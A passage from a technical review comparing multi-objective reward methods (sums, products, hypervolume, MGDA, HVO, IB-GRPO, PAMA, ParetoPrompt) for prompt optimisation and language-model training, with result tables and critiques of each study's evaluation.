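| Shakespeare | Sum | 19.56 | 79.25 | 38.28 | 30.91 | 45.69 |
| Shakespeare | Product | 34.58 | 57.78 | 35.11 | 36.04 | 42.49 |
| Shakespeare | Hypervolume | 25.39 | 67.91 | 38.76 | 32.44 | 44.02 |
| Shakespeare | MGDA | 22.37 | 66.51 | 38.11 | 31.16 | 42.33 |
| Translation | Sum | 32.07 | 32.00 | 46.36 | 65.48 | 36.81 |
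| Translation | Product | 32.95 | 31.70 | 46.47 | 65.98 | 37.04 |
| Translation | Hypervolume | 31.18 | 30.51 | 48.69 | 63.21 | 36.79 |
| Translation | MGDA | 31.46 | 31.85 | 46.03 | 62.87 | 36.45 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two volume-based methods, product and hypervolume, perform better and balance the rewards better than MGDA, and that both avoid the collapse seen with the average.

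The Shakespeare results support most of this. Training on the average produced sentences that were the most archaic but the least faithful. Compared with the average, the product method scored 21 points lower on style and 3 lower on sentiment but 15 higher on content, and its expected product was 17% higher. Hypervolume changed the scores in the same direction but by less, and raised the expected product by 5%. It also beat MGDA on all three scores.

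In translation, of the two volume methods, the product method beat the plain average by 0.5, less than 1%, and hypervolume fell 3.5% below it. Hypervolume had the highest sentiment score and the lowest scores for content and BLEU, so it drifted towards one objective, though only by a point or two. The plain average beat MGDA on all three scores. Jafari and colleagues report objective collapse with the average reward here too, based on scatter plots of individual prompts and inputs. The mean scores in the table show no sign of it, since the average and product methods are within one point of each other on every score.

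The differences are probably small because the two rewards rarely conflict. BERTScore and BLEU both measure closeness to the same reference translation, so a prompt that improves one usually improves the other.

The learned prompts look like RLPrompt's. The product method produced "SHALL SHALL hath hath SHALL", for example. With that prompt, GPT-2 turned "Yes, my lord" into "And shall be, my lord", which scored 97 for style and 56 for content. Another output, "Take thy penalty", changed a single word and scored 98 for content but 44 for style. Jafari and colleagues picked these examples for their high scores. They also describe GPT-2 making a sentence more positive by replacing "crimes" with "good deeds", which reversed its meaning.

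### What weakens the comparison

Jafari and colleagues saved several checkpoints of each policy during training and reported the one with the highest expected product. The product method also trains on this measure, so it was the training signal, the rule for selecting checkpoints and the main test. The expected product therefore can't be neutral evidence that the product method is best, although selecting by it does help the other methods in one respect, by picking the checkpoint at which each was most balanced.

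The methods can also be compared by the lowest of their three average scores, a measure none of them trained on. In the Shakespeare task, the product method scores 34.6, hypervolume 25.4, MGDA 22.4 and the average 19.6. The order is the same as before, so the product method's advantage in this task doesn't depend on the choice of measure. In translation, the average does best, at 32.0, and hypervolume does worst, at 30.5.

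With three seeds and no error bars in the table, both the lead of 0.5 in translation and hypervolume's deficit of 2.3 could easily be chance. The 15-point difference in content is harder to attribute to chance.

The paper doesn't state the unit of the expected product, and it can't be per cent like the other columns. If every score is between 0 and 1, a product is never larger than its smallest factor, so the average product in translation could not exceed 32%. Thousandths would fit, which would make the product method's lead in translation 0.0005.

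If the unit is thousandths, the column also shows how the scores combine in individual outputs. In the Shakespeare task, the product of the sum method's three average scores is 0.059, but the average of the individual outputs' products is only 0.031. Outputs that did well on one score therefore tended to do badly on another, and were less balanced than the averages suggest. In translation, the average product is higher than the product of the averages, at 0.065 against 0.048, which fits the view that the objectives there hardly conflict.

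A product also depends on where zero is. Ordinary BERTScores for English text rarely fall far below 0.8, so content averages of 20 to 35 points suggest a rescaled version, in which unrelated sentences score about zero. With the ordinary version, replacing an unrelated sentence with a perfect copy would raise the product by only about a quarter, and the product method might have done as badly on content as the average did.

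Jafari and colleagues also don't compare the product with an unequally weighted average. The plain average gives each reward a third of the weight, and a designer who noticed the low content scores could raise the weight on content. The product did better than equal weights in one task, but the paper doesn't show that it does better than a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. The product does spare the designer the search for those weights.

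Both frozen models are small and old. Jafari and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because it is weak at changing style, so the result depends more on the prompt. They did not try larger models because of the computing power required.

### Tests with larger frozen models

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with a large, recent frozen model. *Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used the sum, the product and a form of hypervolume as baselines for its own method, which a later section covers. The steering policy was again a small perceptron on distilGPT-2. It steered GPT-2 XL in rewriting negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, and RoBERTa-large in classifying texts.

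In the rewriting task, the objectives were positive sentiment, similar content and the grammatical quality of the prompt itself. In classification, they were accuracy and the prompt's grammatical quality. Zhao and colleagues used each trained policy to write 64 prompts and measured the hypervolume of the whole set.

| Task | Sum | Product | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting reviews | 572 | 725 | 1,429 |
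| Film reviews, two classes | 76.5 | 63.3 | 77.2 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 32.0 | 27.4 | 36.2 |
| Yahoo topics | 39.8 | 27.5 | 42.2 |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 35.5 | 27.0 | 40.4 |

Here hypervolume came first in all four classification tasks, and the product, which did best in MORL-Prompt, came last. Hypervolume's lead on two-class film reviews, however, is well within the variation between runs.

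The two studies measured different things, so this is not a failed replication. Jafari and colleagues measured how balanced the typical output was. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the range of trade-offs a set of prompts covered, and a policy that has learned one good compromise does poorly on that test. In the rewriting task, only 6.6 of the product policy's 64 prompts were non-dominated on average, compared with 14.7 for the sum. The hypervolume rewards also differed. MORL-Prompt rewarded each prompt for the hypervolume of its own outputs, whereas Zhao and colleagues rewarded each prompt for what it added to the best front found so far in training, and so rewarded the coverage that their test measured.

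Recent work with larger frozen models mostly searches for prompts without training a policy. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) selects from a given list of prompts for Llama 3, and *MO-CAPO* (2026) compares candidate prompts by dominance. Neither paper compares averages, products and hypervolume as training signals.

*When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) shows how hypervolume can mislead as a measure of progress. A frozen model, Qwen3-8B, grades news summaries on four criteria, and a larger model rewrites its instructions in response to written criticism. In six of ten set-ups, no rewritten prompt agreed with human graders better than the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". Yet hypervolume tended to rise during the search, and in the set-up where it finished highest, the starting prompt was still the best on average. Darshan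 and Divekar computed hypervolume over all the prompts collected so far, so adding a prompt could never reduce it. A rising curve therefore shows that the search found new specialised prompts, but not that any single prompt got better.

### Common directions in whole-model training

MGDA is practical in MORL-Prompt because the steering policy is small. Three gradients for its 3.1 million weights take up about 37 megabytes, compared with 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers who want a common direction for a whole model therefore have to approximate it.

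Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to find the direction. They trained Mistral-7B itself with PPO to be helpful and harmless, and MGDA worked reasonably well. On one dataset, it raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.34 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 5.94. Their version, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest combination, so that a small gradient no longer controls the step. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the losses would then fall at rates of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of equally. GAPO reached 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) argues that dividing by length removes too much information, because an objective that has finished improving then counts as much as one that has barely started.

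Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA), by He and Maghsudi, avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. They estimate that MGDA with ten objectives and 10 billion weights takes $10^{12}$ operations to find a direction, while PAMA takes 10. That saving is small compared with the computation for running a model of that size, which takes about $10^{12}$ operations just to read 50 tokens. PAMA saves more by not computing and storing the separate gradients.

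PAMA makes two changes. It first sets every negative advantage to zero, so training never pushes an output's probability down directly. It then replaces the length of the combined gradient with an upper bound that contains only the advantages, which are single numbers. The weights that minimise this bound have a simple solution. An output's training signal is its smallest advantage:

$$A = \min_i\, \max(A_i, 0).$$

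PAMA reinforces an output only if it is better than expected on every objective. An output with advantages of 1.2 and 0.4 gets 0.4, and one with 1.2 and −0.1 gets 0.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the proof seems to fail if the rule applies to each output separately, as their pseudocode suggests. Suppose a policy writes the previous section's outputs A, B and C with equal probability. The average score is 0.583 on each objective. A and B are each below average on one objective, and C, at 0.55, is slightly below average on both. All three training signals are therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change. But shifting some probability from C to A and B in equal shares would raise both averages, so the policy is not at a Pareto stationary point.

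He and Maghsudi trained the language models directly, using LoRA for LLaMA-2, rather than training a separate steering policy. They compared PAMA with an equally simple weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that also works from the advantages. The table shows the mean rewards on the test set.

| Model and objective | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
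| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA was best on both objectives in training curves averaged over eight seeds. It also led on both objectives, humour and length, on GPT-2 XL, with one seed. He and Maghsudi write that PAMA optimised both objectives on LLaMA-2 too, but its responses were the most harmless and by far the shortest. It made a different trade-off from the other methods and did not dominate them. That experiment also used one seed.

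PAMA did much worse in an independent test by Lu and Jiang, who compared nine ways of combining rewards on MATH-500, training whole models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. It failed to learn on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. One likely reason is that the models started with a perfect score for conciseness. If every output scores 1.0 on an objective, no output has a positive advantage on it, and the smallest advantage is zero for all outputs. Even when scores can still improve, the rule discards more outputs as objectives are added. If an output has an even chance of being above average on each of ten unrelated objectives, only about one in a thousand outputs is above average on all of them.

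MGDA did learn, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B its accuracy later fell by 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method on the two Qwen2.5 models compared. The equally weighted sum lost 0.14. On Qwen3-1.7B the reverse happened: MGDA improved all three objectives, and only the weighted sum lost accuracy. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the choice of method, so it is risky to extend MORL-Prompt's ranking from GPT-2 to the models people use now.

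## HVO and IB-GRPO: indicators inside group-relative training

MORL-Prompt compared sums, products and hypervolume using soft Q-learning and small, old models. Later, HVO added a product to GRPO, and IB-GRPO added an epsilon indicator. Both methods train an entire 7-billion-weight language model, so their experiments test the reward signal but not steering by a small network. Their formulas need only the reward vectors of a group of outputs, so they would also work for training an advisor or a UniR module, but neither paper tests this.

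### HVO: a product with a moving reference point

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, introduced HVO (hypervolume optimisation) in October 2025. For each output $i$ in a group, the reward is

$$r_i = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \min\Big(\epsilon,\; v^{(i)}_k - \min_j v^{(j)}_k + \delta\Big).$$

Each factor is the distance between the output's score on objective $k$ and the lowest score in the group, plus an offset $\delta = 0.1$ that keeps the factor above zero. A cap of $\epsilon = 0.99$ keeps it below 1. (The published formula also raises each factor to the power $-w^k$, but every $w^k$ is set to −1, so the powers disappear.)

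In the group of outputs A = (0.9, 0.3), B = (0.3, 0.9) and C = (0.55, 0.55) from the section on scalarisation, the lowest score on each objective is 0.3. A and B each receive a reward of $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, and C receives $0.35 \times 0.35 = 0.1225$. GRPO then gives C an advantage of 1.41 and the other two −0.71, the same advantages as if the reward were the product of the two original scores.

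HVO's formula measures the volume of each output separately, from a reference point just below the group's worst scores, so it is a scalarisation, although Song and colleagues describe it as optimising the hypervolume indicator directly. No output's reward depends on how much it adds to the hypervolume of the whole group, which is 0.1925 measured from the same point.

Because the reference point moves with the group's minimum, the designer doesn't have to decide where zero is, as they would with a product of raw scores. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score raises the minimum by the same amount, so the rewards don't change.

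### How other outputs can reverse the ranking

GRPO's comparison with the group keeps the rewards in the same order, but HVO's minimum can change that order. Suppose the policy also samples D = (0, 0.3), which A, B and C all dominate.

| Output | Reward in the group A, B, C | Reward after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.070 | 0.099 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0.2275 |
| D | – | 0.010 |

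B now beats C, although neither output has changed, because D lowers the reference point for helpfulness from 0.2 to −0.1. The greater distance from the reference point puts more weight on harmlessness, so one very unhelpful sample reduces the relative weight of helpfulness in the update.

Song and colleagues say they follow the common practice of placing the reference point slightly below the nadir point, which combines the worst scores on the Pareto front. But HVO takes its minimum over every output in the group, including D, which is not on the front and would not move the nadir point.

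A similar problem affected IBEA, an evolutionary algorithm that rescales each objective using the best and worst scores in the current population. On one standard test problem, 99% of the non-dominated solutions found by its hypervolume variant lay in a border region covering a third of the front. Li, Özcan and colleagues (2017), in *A Modified Indicator-based Evolutionary Algorithm (mIBEA)*, removed the dominated solutions before rescaling, and the share fell to 53%. HVO could use the same fix by taking its minimum over only the non-dominated outputs.

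HVO's preference for C also depends on having both A and B in the group. If a policy has learned to write C and samples seven copies of it and one A, the minimum for helpfulness becomes C's own score. C's reward is $0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.035$ and A's is $0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.045$, so A gets an advantage of 2.65 and each copy of C gets −0.38. An ordinary product measured from zero would have favoured C, by 0.3025 to 0.27. When there are two objectives and the group contains only two different reward vectors, neither of which dominates the other, HVO always ranks them as an equally weighted sum would.

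The same happens when all the outputs are similar. If the differences shrink to a tenth of their size, A, B and C become (0.36, 0.30), (0.30, 0.36) and (0.325, 0.325). A's reward is then 0.0160, slightly above C's 0.0156. The offset of 0.1 is now larger than any difference between scores in the group, and a product with a distant reference point behaves like a sum. In this example, C ranks first only if the best and worst scores on an objective differ by at least 0.096.

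### Summaries of news and legislation

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail and US bills from BillSum, sampling eight summaries per document. A scoring model called UniEval rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

With UniEval's scores as the only reward, the summaries collapsed in length during training. Song and colleagues therefore added a length reward,

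$$R = \frac{1}{1 + (x/16)^2},$$

where $x$ is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (the document's length divided by the summary's) and the average ratio for human summaries. Suppose human summaries are on average a fourteenth of the article's length. For an article of 700 words, a 50-word summary earns 1 and a 10-word summary earns only 0.08. But a 100-word summary still earns 0.84, and copying the entire article earns 0.60, because the compression ratio cannot fall below 1 by shortening nothing. The reward prevents collapse much more strongly than it prevents long-windedness.

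The baseline is GRPO with an equally weighted sum. "Overall" in the next table is the average of the four UniEval scores.

| Dataset and model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, untrained | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| CNN/DailyMail, GRPO | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| CNN/DailyMail, HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
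| BillSum, untrained | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| BillSum, GRPO | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| BillSum, HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |

On BillSum, HVO's average scores dominate GRPO's. GRPO's consistency there also fell below the untrained model's, a mild case of objective collapse that HVO avoided. On CNN/DailyMail, HVO's relevance score was 0.02 lower, but its other three scores were higher.

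It is hard to tell how much of HVO's lead comes from the product. Song and colleagues list the length reward's settings with HVO's and don't make clear whether the GRPO baseline used that reward too. If it didn't, the length reward could account for part of the lead. If summaries of the same article usually score within 0.1 of one another, HVO's formula would rank them much as the baseline's sum does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the wider spread of scores under HVO doesn't make the advantages larger, although Song and colleagues say it strengthens the advantage signal.

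The paper's other main measure, the "HV score", uses the same formula as training. On CNN/DailyMail, HVO scores 3.258 and GRPO 1.938, both in thousandths. Applying the formula to each model's average scores, with the minimum taken over the eight models in the comparison, reproduces these figures almost exactly. The score therefore depends on which other models are in the table. Without PEGASUS, an older summarisation model with low relevance, HVO would score about 1.31 and GRPO 0.79. HVO still leads, but it has an advantage because it is evaluated with the formula it was trained on.

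The UniEval scores are not independent evidence either, since they are the rewards. An earlier paper, *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024), trained the older summarisation models BART and T5 on the same four rewards and two datasets, again changing the whole model. It also reported QuestEval, which was not one of the rewards and checks whether questions about the document and the summary have matching answers. On CNN/DailyMail, the better of the paper's methods raised BART's overall UniEval score from 0.867 to 0.891, but QuestEval fell from 0.594 to 0.556. This may be because the trained models wrote shorter summaries, which answered fewer questions.

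On BillSum, the independent evidence was more favourable. QuestEval rose slightly, and three people with experience of government documents preferred the trained model's summaries. They rated them 4.55 for including only important content, compared with 3.81 before training, but they read summaries of only ten documents. HVO has had no such check, so it is unclear whether readers would notice its gains on UniEval.

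Ryu and colleagues also provide stronger evidence than HVO does that a plain sum can fail at this task. When they trained a larger BART model on BillSum with the sum of the four rewards, fluency fell from 0.864 to 0.465 while the other three scores rose above 0.91. Rewarding only the lowest of the four scores for each summary raised all four. An independent metric can also miss such a loss of fluency, since QuestEval rated the sum-trained model highest.

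HVO's claim to perform about as well as GPT-4 rests on similar scores, 0.943 to 0.921 on CNN/DailyMail. The GPT-4 scores match the GPT-4 scores Ryu and colleagues reported to the third decimal on every criterion, which suggests Song and colleagues took them from that earlier paper. Ryu and colleagues used a revised CNN/DailyMail test set, which Song and colleagues don't mention using.

### IB-GRPO: how easily could another output match this one?

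Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, replaced the product with the additive epsilon indicator in January 2026. For each pair of outputs, they compute $I_{\epsilon+}(v^{(j)}, v^{(i)})$, the amount that output $j$ would need on every score to match or beat output $i$. They turn these amounts into a fitness for output $i$,

$$F_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{I_{\epsilon+}(v^{(j)}, v^{(i)})}{\kappa}\right),$$

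and standardise the fitness values within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, to get the advantages. (They also add a small constant to the standard deviation.)

Output $i$ receives a penalty for each other output. The penalty is close to 0 if the other output would need a large improvement to match $i$, 1 if the two have the same scores, and more than 1 if the other output is better on every objective. The scale $\kappa$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how fast the penalty changes.

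In the group A, B and C, A would need 0.25 more harmlessness to match C, and B would need 0.25 more helpfulness. To match A, C needs 0.35 and B needs 0.6. The fitness values are therefore

$$F_C = -2e^{-5} \approx -0.0135, \qquad F_A = F_B = -e^{-7} - e^{-12} \approx -0.0009.$$

A and B get advantages of 0.71 and C gets −1.41, the exact opposite of HVO's result. The indicator penalises C because the other two come closer to matching it. C would come first only if it scored about 0.62 or more on both objectives, which is just above the straight line from A to B. In this group, the indicator therefore behaves much like a weighted sum.

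The preference for specialised outputs almost disappears once the group contains a clearly bad output. If we add D = (0, 0.3) again, its fitness is about −553, mostly because B and C beat it by wide margins on both scores. After standardisation, A, B and C all get an advantage of 0.58 and D gets −1.73. IB-GRPO therefore mainly makes dominated outputs less likely when the group contains any, and otherwise favours some trade-offs over others.

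It also penalises repetition, as hypervolume contributions do. In the group with seven copies of C and one A, each C has a fitness of about −6 and A has −0.006. A gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as under HVO, but here it gets it because it differs from the other seven.

The fitness formula comes from IBEA, which Zitzler and Künzli (2004) introduced in *Indicator-Based Selection in Multiobjective Search*. The adaptive version of IBEA that Li and colleagues describe rescales each objective to between 0 and 1, then divides every indicator value by the largest one in the population. IB-GRPO's published formula has neither step. Without rescaling, the units of each reward act as weights, although Wang and colleagues say their method avoids choosing weights. In the example, doubling all the harmlessness scores moves B ahead of A.

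### Does the volume signal vanish when outputs are similar?

Wang and colleagues chose the epsilon indicator because the learning paths that a model suggests for one student tend to be alike. They cite HVO as an example of volume-based rewards, which they argue give almost no signal in this case because each path adds a negligible volume. If the outputs on a front are 0.01 apart on each of two objectives, each one adds an area of about 0.0001. With four objectives, each adds a volume of about 0.00000001. The epsilon indicator still measures a difference of 0.01 in both cases.

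This argument is about how much an output adds to the hypervolume of a set, and HVO doesn't use that quantity. HVO's offset also keeps small differences from becoming negligible. An output that is 0.01 above the minimum on two objectives scores $0.11^2 = 0.0121$, which is 21% more than the $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for an output at the minimum on both. With four objectives, the same margin on each gives a score 46% higher.

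A small difference in reward also doesn't have to mean a small update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group where the differences had shrunk to a tenth, HVO's rewards differed by less than 0.0004, but the advantages were 0.71 and −1.41. The division fails only if the rewards are so small that rounding errors matter, or if the constant added to the standard deviation is comparable to it in size. That could happen with HVO, since four factors of 0.1 multiply to 0.0001.

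A better argument against contributions is that every dominated output contributes zero, so a near miss gets the same reward as a hopeless attempt. The epsilon indicator distinguishes the two, but HVO's product does too. IB-GRPO and HVO may even agree when outputs are similar. In the shrunken group, both favour A and B over C.

### Learning paths for simulated students

IB-GRPO's task is to write a sequence of 5, 10 or 20 concepts for a student to practise, given the student's goals and last 50 answers. Each path gets four scores:

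- The learning effect is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. A student who goes from 40 to 70 on a test with a maximum of 100 has a learning effect of 0.5.
- The difficulty score is high if the concepts are neither too easy nor too hard for that student.
- The length score is 1 if the path is within one step of the requested length. Otherwise it is negative and falls by 0.1 for each further step.
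- The diversity score is high if the path shares few pairs of consecutive concepts with the other paths in the group.

Before the reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to imitate paths from a genetic algorithm and older recommendation agents, because they reasoned that GRPO needs a group of varied and fairly good paths to learn from. The next table compares the final learning effect with that of the best baseline in each setting.

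| Dataset and path length | Best baseline | Learning effect | IB-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junyi, 5 | CSEAL | 0.409 | 0.612 |
| Junyi, 10 | GenAL | 0.424 | 0.644 |
| Junyi, 20 | ReAL | 0.572 | 0.774 |
| ASSIST09, 5 | Actor-critic | 0.382 | 0.422 |
| ASSIST09, 10 | GEPKSD | 0.474 | 0.514 |
| ASSIST09, 20 | GEPKSD | 0.584 | 0.591 |

Wang and colleagues used a simulator instead of real students, because logs of past exercises can't show how a student would have responded to a different path. The simulator is a neural network trained on those logs to predict what a student has mastered. The same kind of simulated feedback supplied both the training reward and the test score, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors would still have done well in the test, even though the test students were new.

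GenAL and ReAL prompt a language model without training it. Their figures are copied from their own papers instead of coming from new runs in the same simulator, which weakens the comparison on Junyi. However, IB-GRPO has a larger lead over the baselines that Wang and colleagues ran themselves, the best of which scored 0.395 at length 10 and 0.495 at length 20.

The larger problem is that the table doesn't isolate the indicator's effect. IB-GRPO also had a stronger starting point than the baselines, because it was first trained to imitate two of them, CSEAL and GEPKSD, along with the best results from the genetic algorithm. On ASSIST09 with 20 concepts, it finished only 0.007 ahead of GEPKSD, one of the methods it had imitated.

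Wang and colleagues ran the right experiment to isolate the indicator. They trained the same model in the same way with HVO and with GDPO (covered in a later section), which rescales each reward separately. But they show the results only in a chart that rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the methods, so a difference of 0.001 could look the same as a difference of 0.3. They report that IB-GRPO had the best overall balance, while HVO and GDPO often met the length requirement but did worse on difficulty and diversity.

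HVO's formula may explain that pattern. A path that misses the requested length scores at least 1.1 less than one that meets it. With Song and colleagues' settings, the path with the lowest length score in a group gets a factor of 0.1 for length and every path of the right length gets 0.99, so length alone can change the reward tenfold. A length score between 0 and 1 with no sudden drop might have given HVO a better balance.

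### Dominance ranks and dominance pairs

Two 2026 methods, which also train whole models, use dominance within the group more directly. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents to answer correctly with few tool calls. Their system, ParetoPO, first trains with a weighted sum that it adjusts by hypervolume, an approach left to the next section. It then sorts each group into ranks. Outputs that nothing in the group dominates have rank 1, those dominated only by rank 1 have rank 2, and so on. An output of rank $\rho$ gets

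$$A_i = N - \rho + 1 + \beta\,(\hat{r}_i - 0.5),$$

where $N$ is the number of ranks, $\hat{r}_i$ is its weighted sum rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the rank, and $\beta$ is at most 1. A better rank therefore always beats a better weighted sum.

On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO got 80.0% right with 0.9 tool calls per problem. Without the ranking, it got 77.0% right with 1.0 calls. The difference of 15 problems out of 500 suggests that the ranking helps but doesn't settle it. The reward weights still matter. With 80% of the weight on efficiency, accuracy fell to 71.5% and tool calls to 0.6. Outputs A, B and C all have rank 1, so the weighted sum alone decides their order, and C comes last.

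In *GPDPO* (October 2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues started from a method that ignores any output with an above-average score on one reward and a below-average score on another. They found that this rule depends heavily on which other outputs are in the group. When they kept the same outputs and enlarged the group from 4 to 64, the rule's decision changed for 16% of them with two rewards and 27% with three. The rule also discards useful comparisons. If a group consists of A, B, C and E = (0.8, 0.2), every output is above average on one score and below on the other, so the policy learns nothing, although A is clearly better than E.

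GPDPO recovers such cases by adding a second loss for pairs in which one output dominates the other and at least one of the two was ignored. The loss makes the dominating output more likely relative to the dominated one, much like direct preference optimisation. In experiments on tool use with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights, 88% of the ignored outputs dominated or were dominated by another output in their group when there were two rewards, and 87% when there were three. Xu and colleagues report that GPDPO beat GRPO, GDPO and the filtering method it extends.

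The number of such pairs depends on how many rewards there are and how closely they agree. With two unrelated rewards and no ties, one output dominates the other in half of all pairs. With ten such rewards, this happens in about one pair in 500. The group A, B and C has no such pairs, so the second loss has no effect on which trade-off the policy learns.

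## ParetoPrompt, HaM and hypervolume-guided weights: learning many trade-offs

If no output dominates another, dominance doesn't determine which trade-off a policy should learn. One solution is to learn several trade-offs and let the user choose afterwards. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may not know how much helpfulness it would give up for extra harmlessness until it has seen answers that make different trade-offs. A prompt trained for balance, like those of Jafari and colleagues, offers only one compromise.

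Mukherjee and colleagues call a method *a priori* if the user has to state a preference before training or generation, and *a posteriori* if the user chooses from finished solutions. Guides that take the user's weights at inference are a priori, because the user has to express a preference in numbers before generation. The policy in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) is also a priori. It takes stated preferences as an input and covers the trade-offs about as well as separately trained policies. *MOPO* (2025) is a posteriori, because it searches for prompts that make a model write emotional text and gives the user a set of them to choose from.

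Hypervolume, which Zitzler and Thiele introduced in 1998, suits this second approach. Xie and colleagues explain that it rises when solutions get closer to the Pareto front and when they spread out along it.

Circuit design is a natural use for this approach, since an engineer can compare finished designs before building one. In October 2026, *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* trained the language model itself, rather than a separate steering policy, to write circuit code. It rewarded each design for its contribution to the Pareto front. The trained model covered more of the front than the baselines, and simply penalising repeated designs did not produce the same improvement. The benefit is mainly efficiency, because the untrained model may match the trained one if it generates a very large number of designs.

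### ParetoPrompt: learning from pairs of prompts

Zhao and colleagues, whose tests of sum, product and hypervolume rewards appeared in the section on MORL-Prompt, presented their own method, ParetoPrompt, at the conference ICLR 2025. As in those tests, training changes only a small perceptron inside distilGPT-2, and the models that carry out the tasks stay frozen. One training step runs in this order:

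1. A reference policy, which is a recent copy of the steering policy, samples two prompts for the same input.
2. The frozen model responds to each prompt, and scoring programs rate the results on every objective.
3. The training program checks whether one prompt's reward vector dominates the other's.
4. It updates the perceptron with a loss that depends on the answer.

From time to time, the program replaces the reference policy with the current one. Both losses use the quantity

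$$h(z_1, z_2) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2 \mid x)},$$

which is the logarithm of how much the odds of prompt $z_1$ against prompt $z_2$ have changed since the last copy.

If prompt $z_w$ dominates prompt $z_l$, the loss is

$$\left( h(z_w, z_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2.$$

This loss is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Zhao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, so the loss is smallest at $h = 1$, where the odds of the dominating prompt have grown by a factor of 2.7. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which has no such target and keeps pushing the odds up, but IPO usually worked better.

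If neither prompt dominates the other, the loss is

$$\lambda \max\big( |h(z_1, z_2)| - \epsilon,\; 0 \big).$$

With the paper's settings of $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the penalty starts only once the odds between the two prompts have changed by about 10%.

Suppose four prompts lead to the reward vectors A = (0.9, 0.3), B = (0.3, 0.9), C = (0.55, 0.55) and D = (0, 0.3). A, B and C each dominate D, so training makes D less likely. None of A, B and C dominates another, so training keeps their relative odds roughly the same. An equally weighted sum would have favoured A and B, and a product would have favoured C.

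The second loss only preserves the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of non-dominated prompts, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as making those probabilities similar. If A is fifty times as likely as B under that policy, the loss does not correct this. The 10% allowance also resets with every new reference policy. With a new copy every 200 steps, the odds between A and B could change twentyfold over 6,000 steps without any penalty.

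Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that training with the second loss spread the prompts along the whole front in a two-objective version of the review-rewriting task. Without it, the policies produced prompts that clustered around similar trade-offs.

### ParetoPrompt against sums and hypervolume rewards

The next table compares ParetoPrompt with two of the earlier rewards and two other methods, again by the hypervolume of 64 prompts. Every task has the prompt's grammatical quality as one objective. The other objectives are accuracy for classification, and sentiment and content for rewriting. "Pairs ranked by sum" is a control that uses the IPO loss but treats the prompt with the higher total score as the preferred one. The evolutionary search involves no training and uses Llama 2 7B to mutate and recombine prompts.

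| Task | Sum | Hypervolume reward | Pairs ranked by sum | Evolutionary search | ParetoPrompt (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting reviews | 572 | 1,429 | 1,166 | 1,838 | 2,406 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 76.5 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 83.0 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 32.0 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Yahoo topics | 39.8 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 40.7 | 48.2 |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 35.5 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 40.6 |

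In rewriting, ParetoPrompt's hypervolume was four times the sum's and 68% larger than the hypervolume reward's. On average, 35 of its 64 prompts were non-dominated, compared with 13 for the hypervolume reward. Much of the gain came from prompts that preserved the content well. The best content score was 82.9 with ParetoPrompt and 52.6 with the hypervolume reward, while the best sentiment scores were close, at 36.5 and 33.4.

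The classification results are weaker. ParetoPrompt clearly leads on Yahoo topics, but it ties with the hypervolume reward on Yelp and is slightly behind on five-class film reviews. The paper's claim that ParetoPrompt "consistently outperforms" methods based on objective values is therefore too strong.

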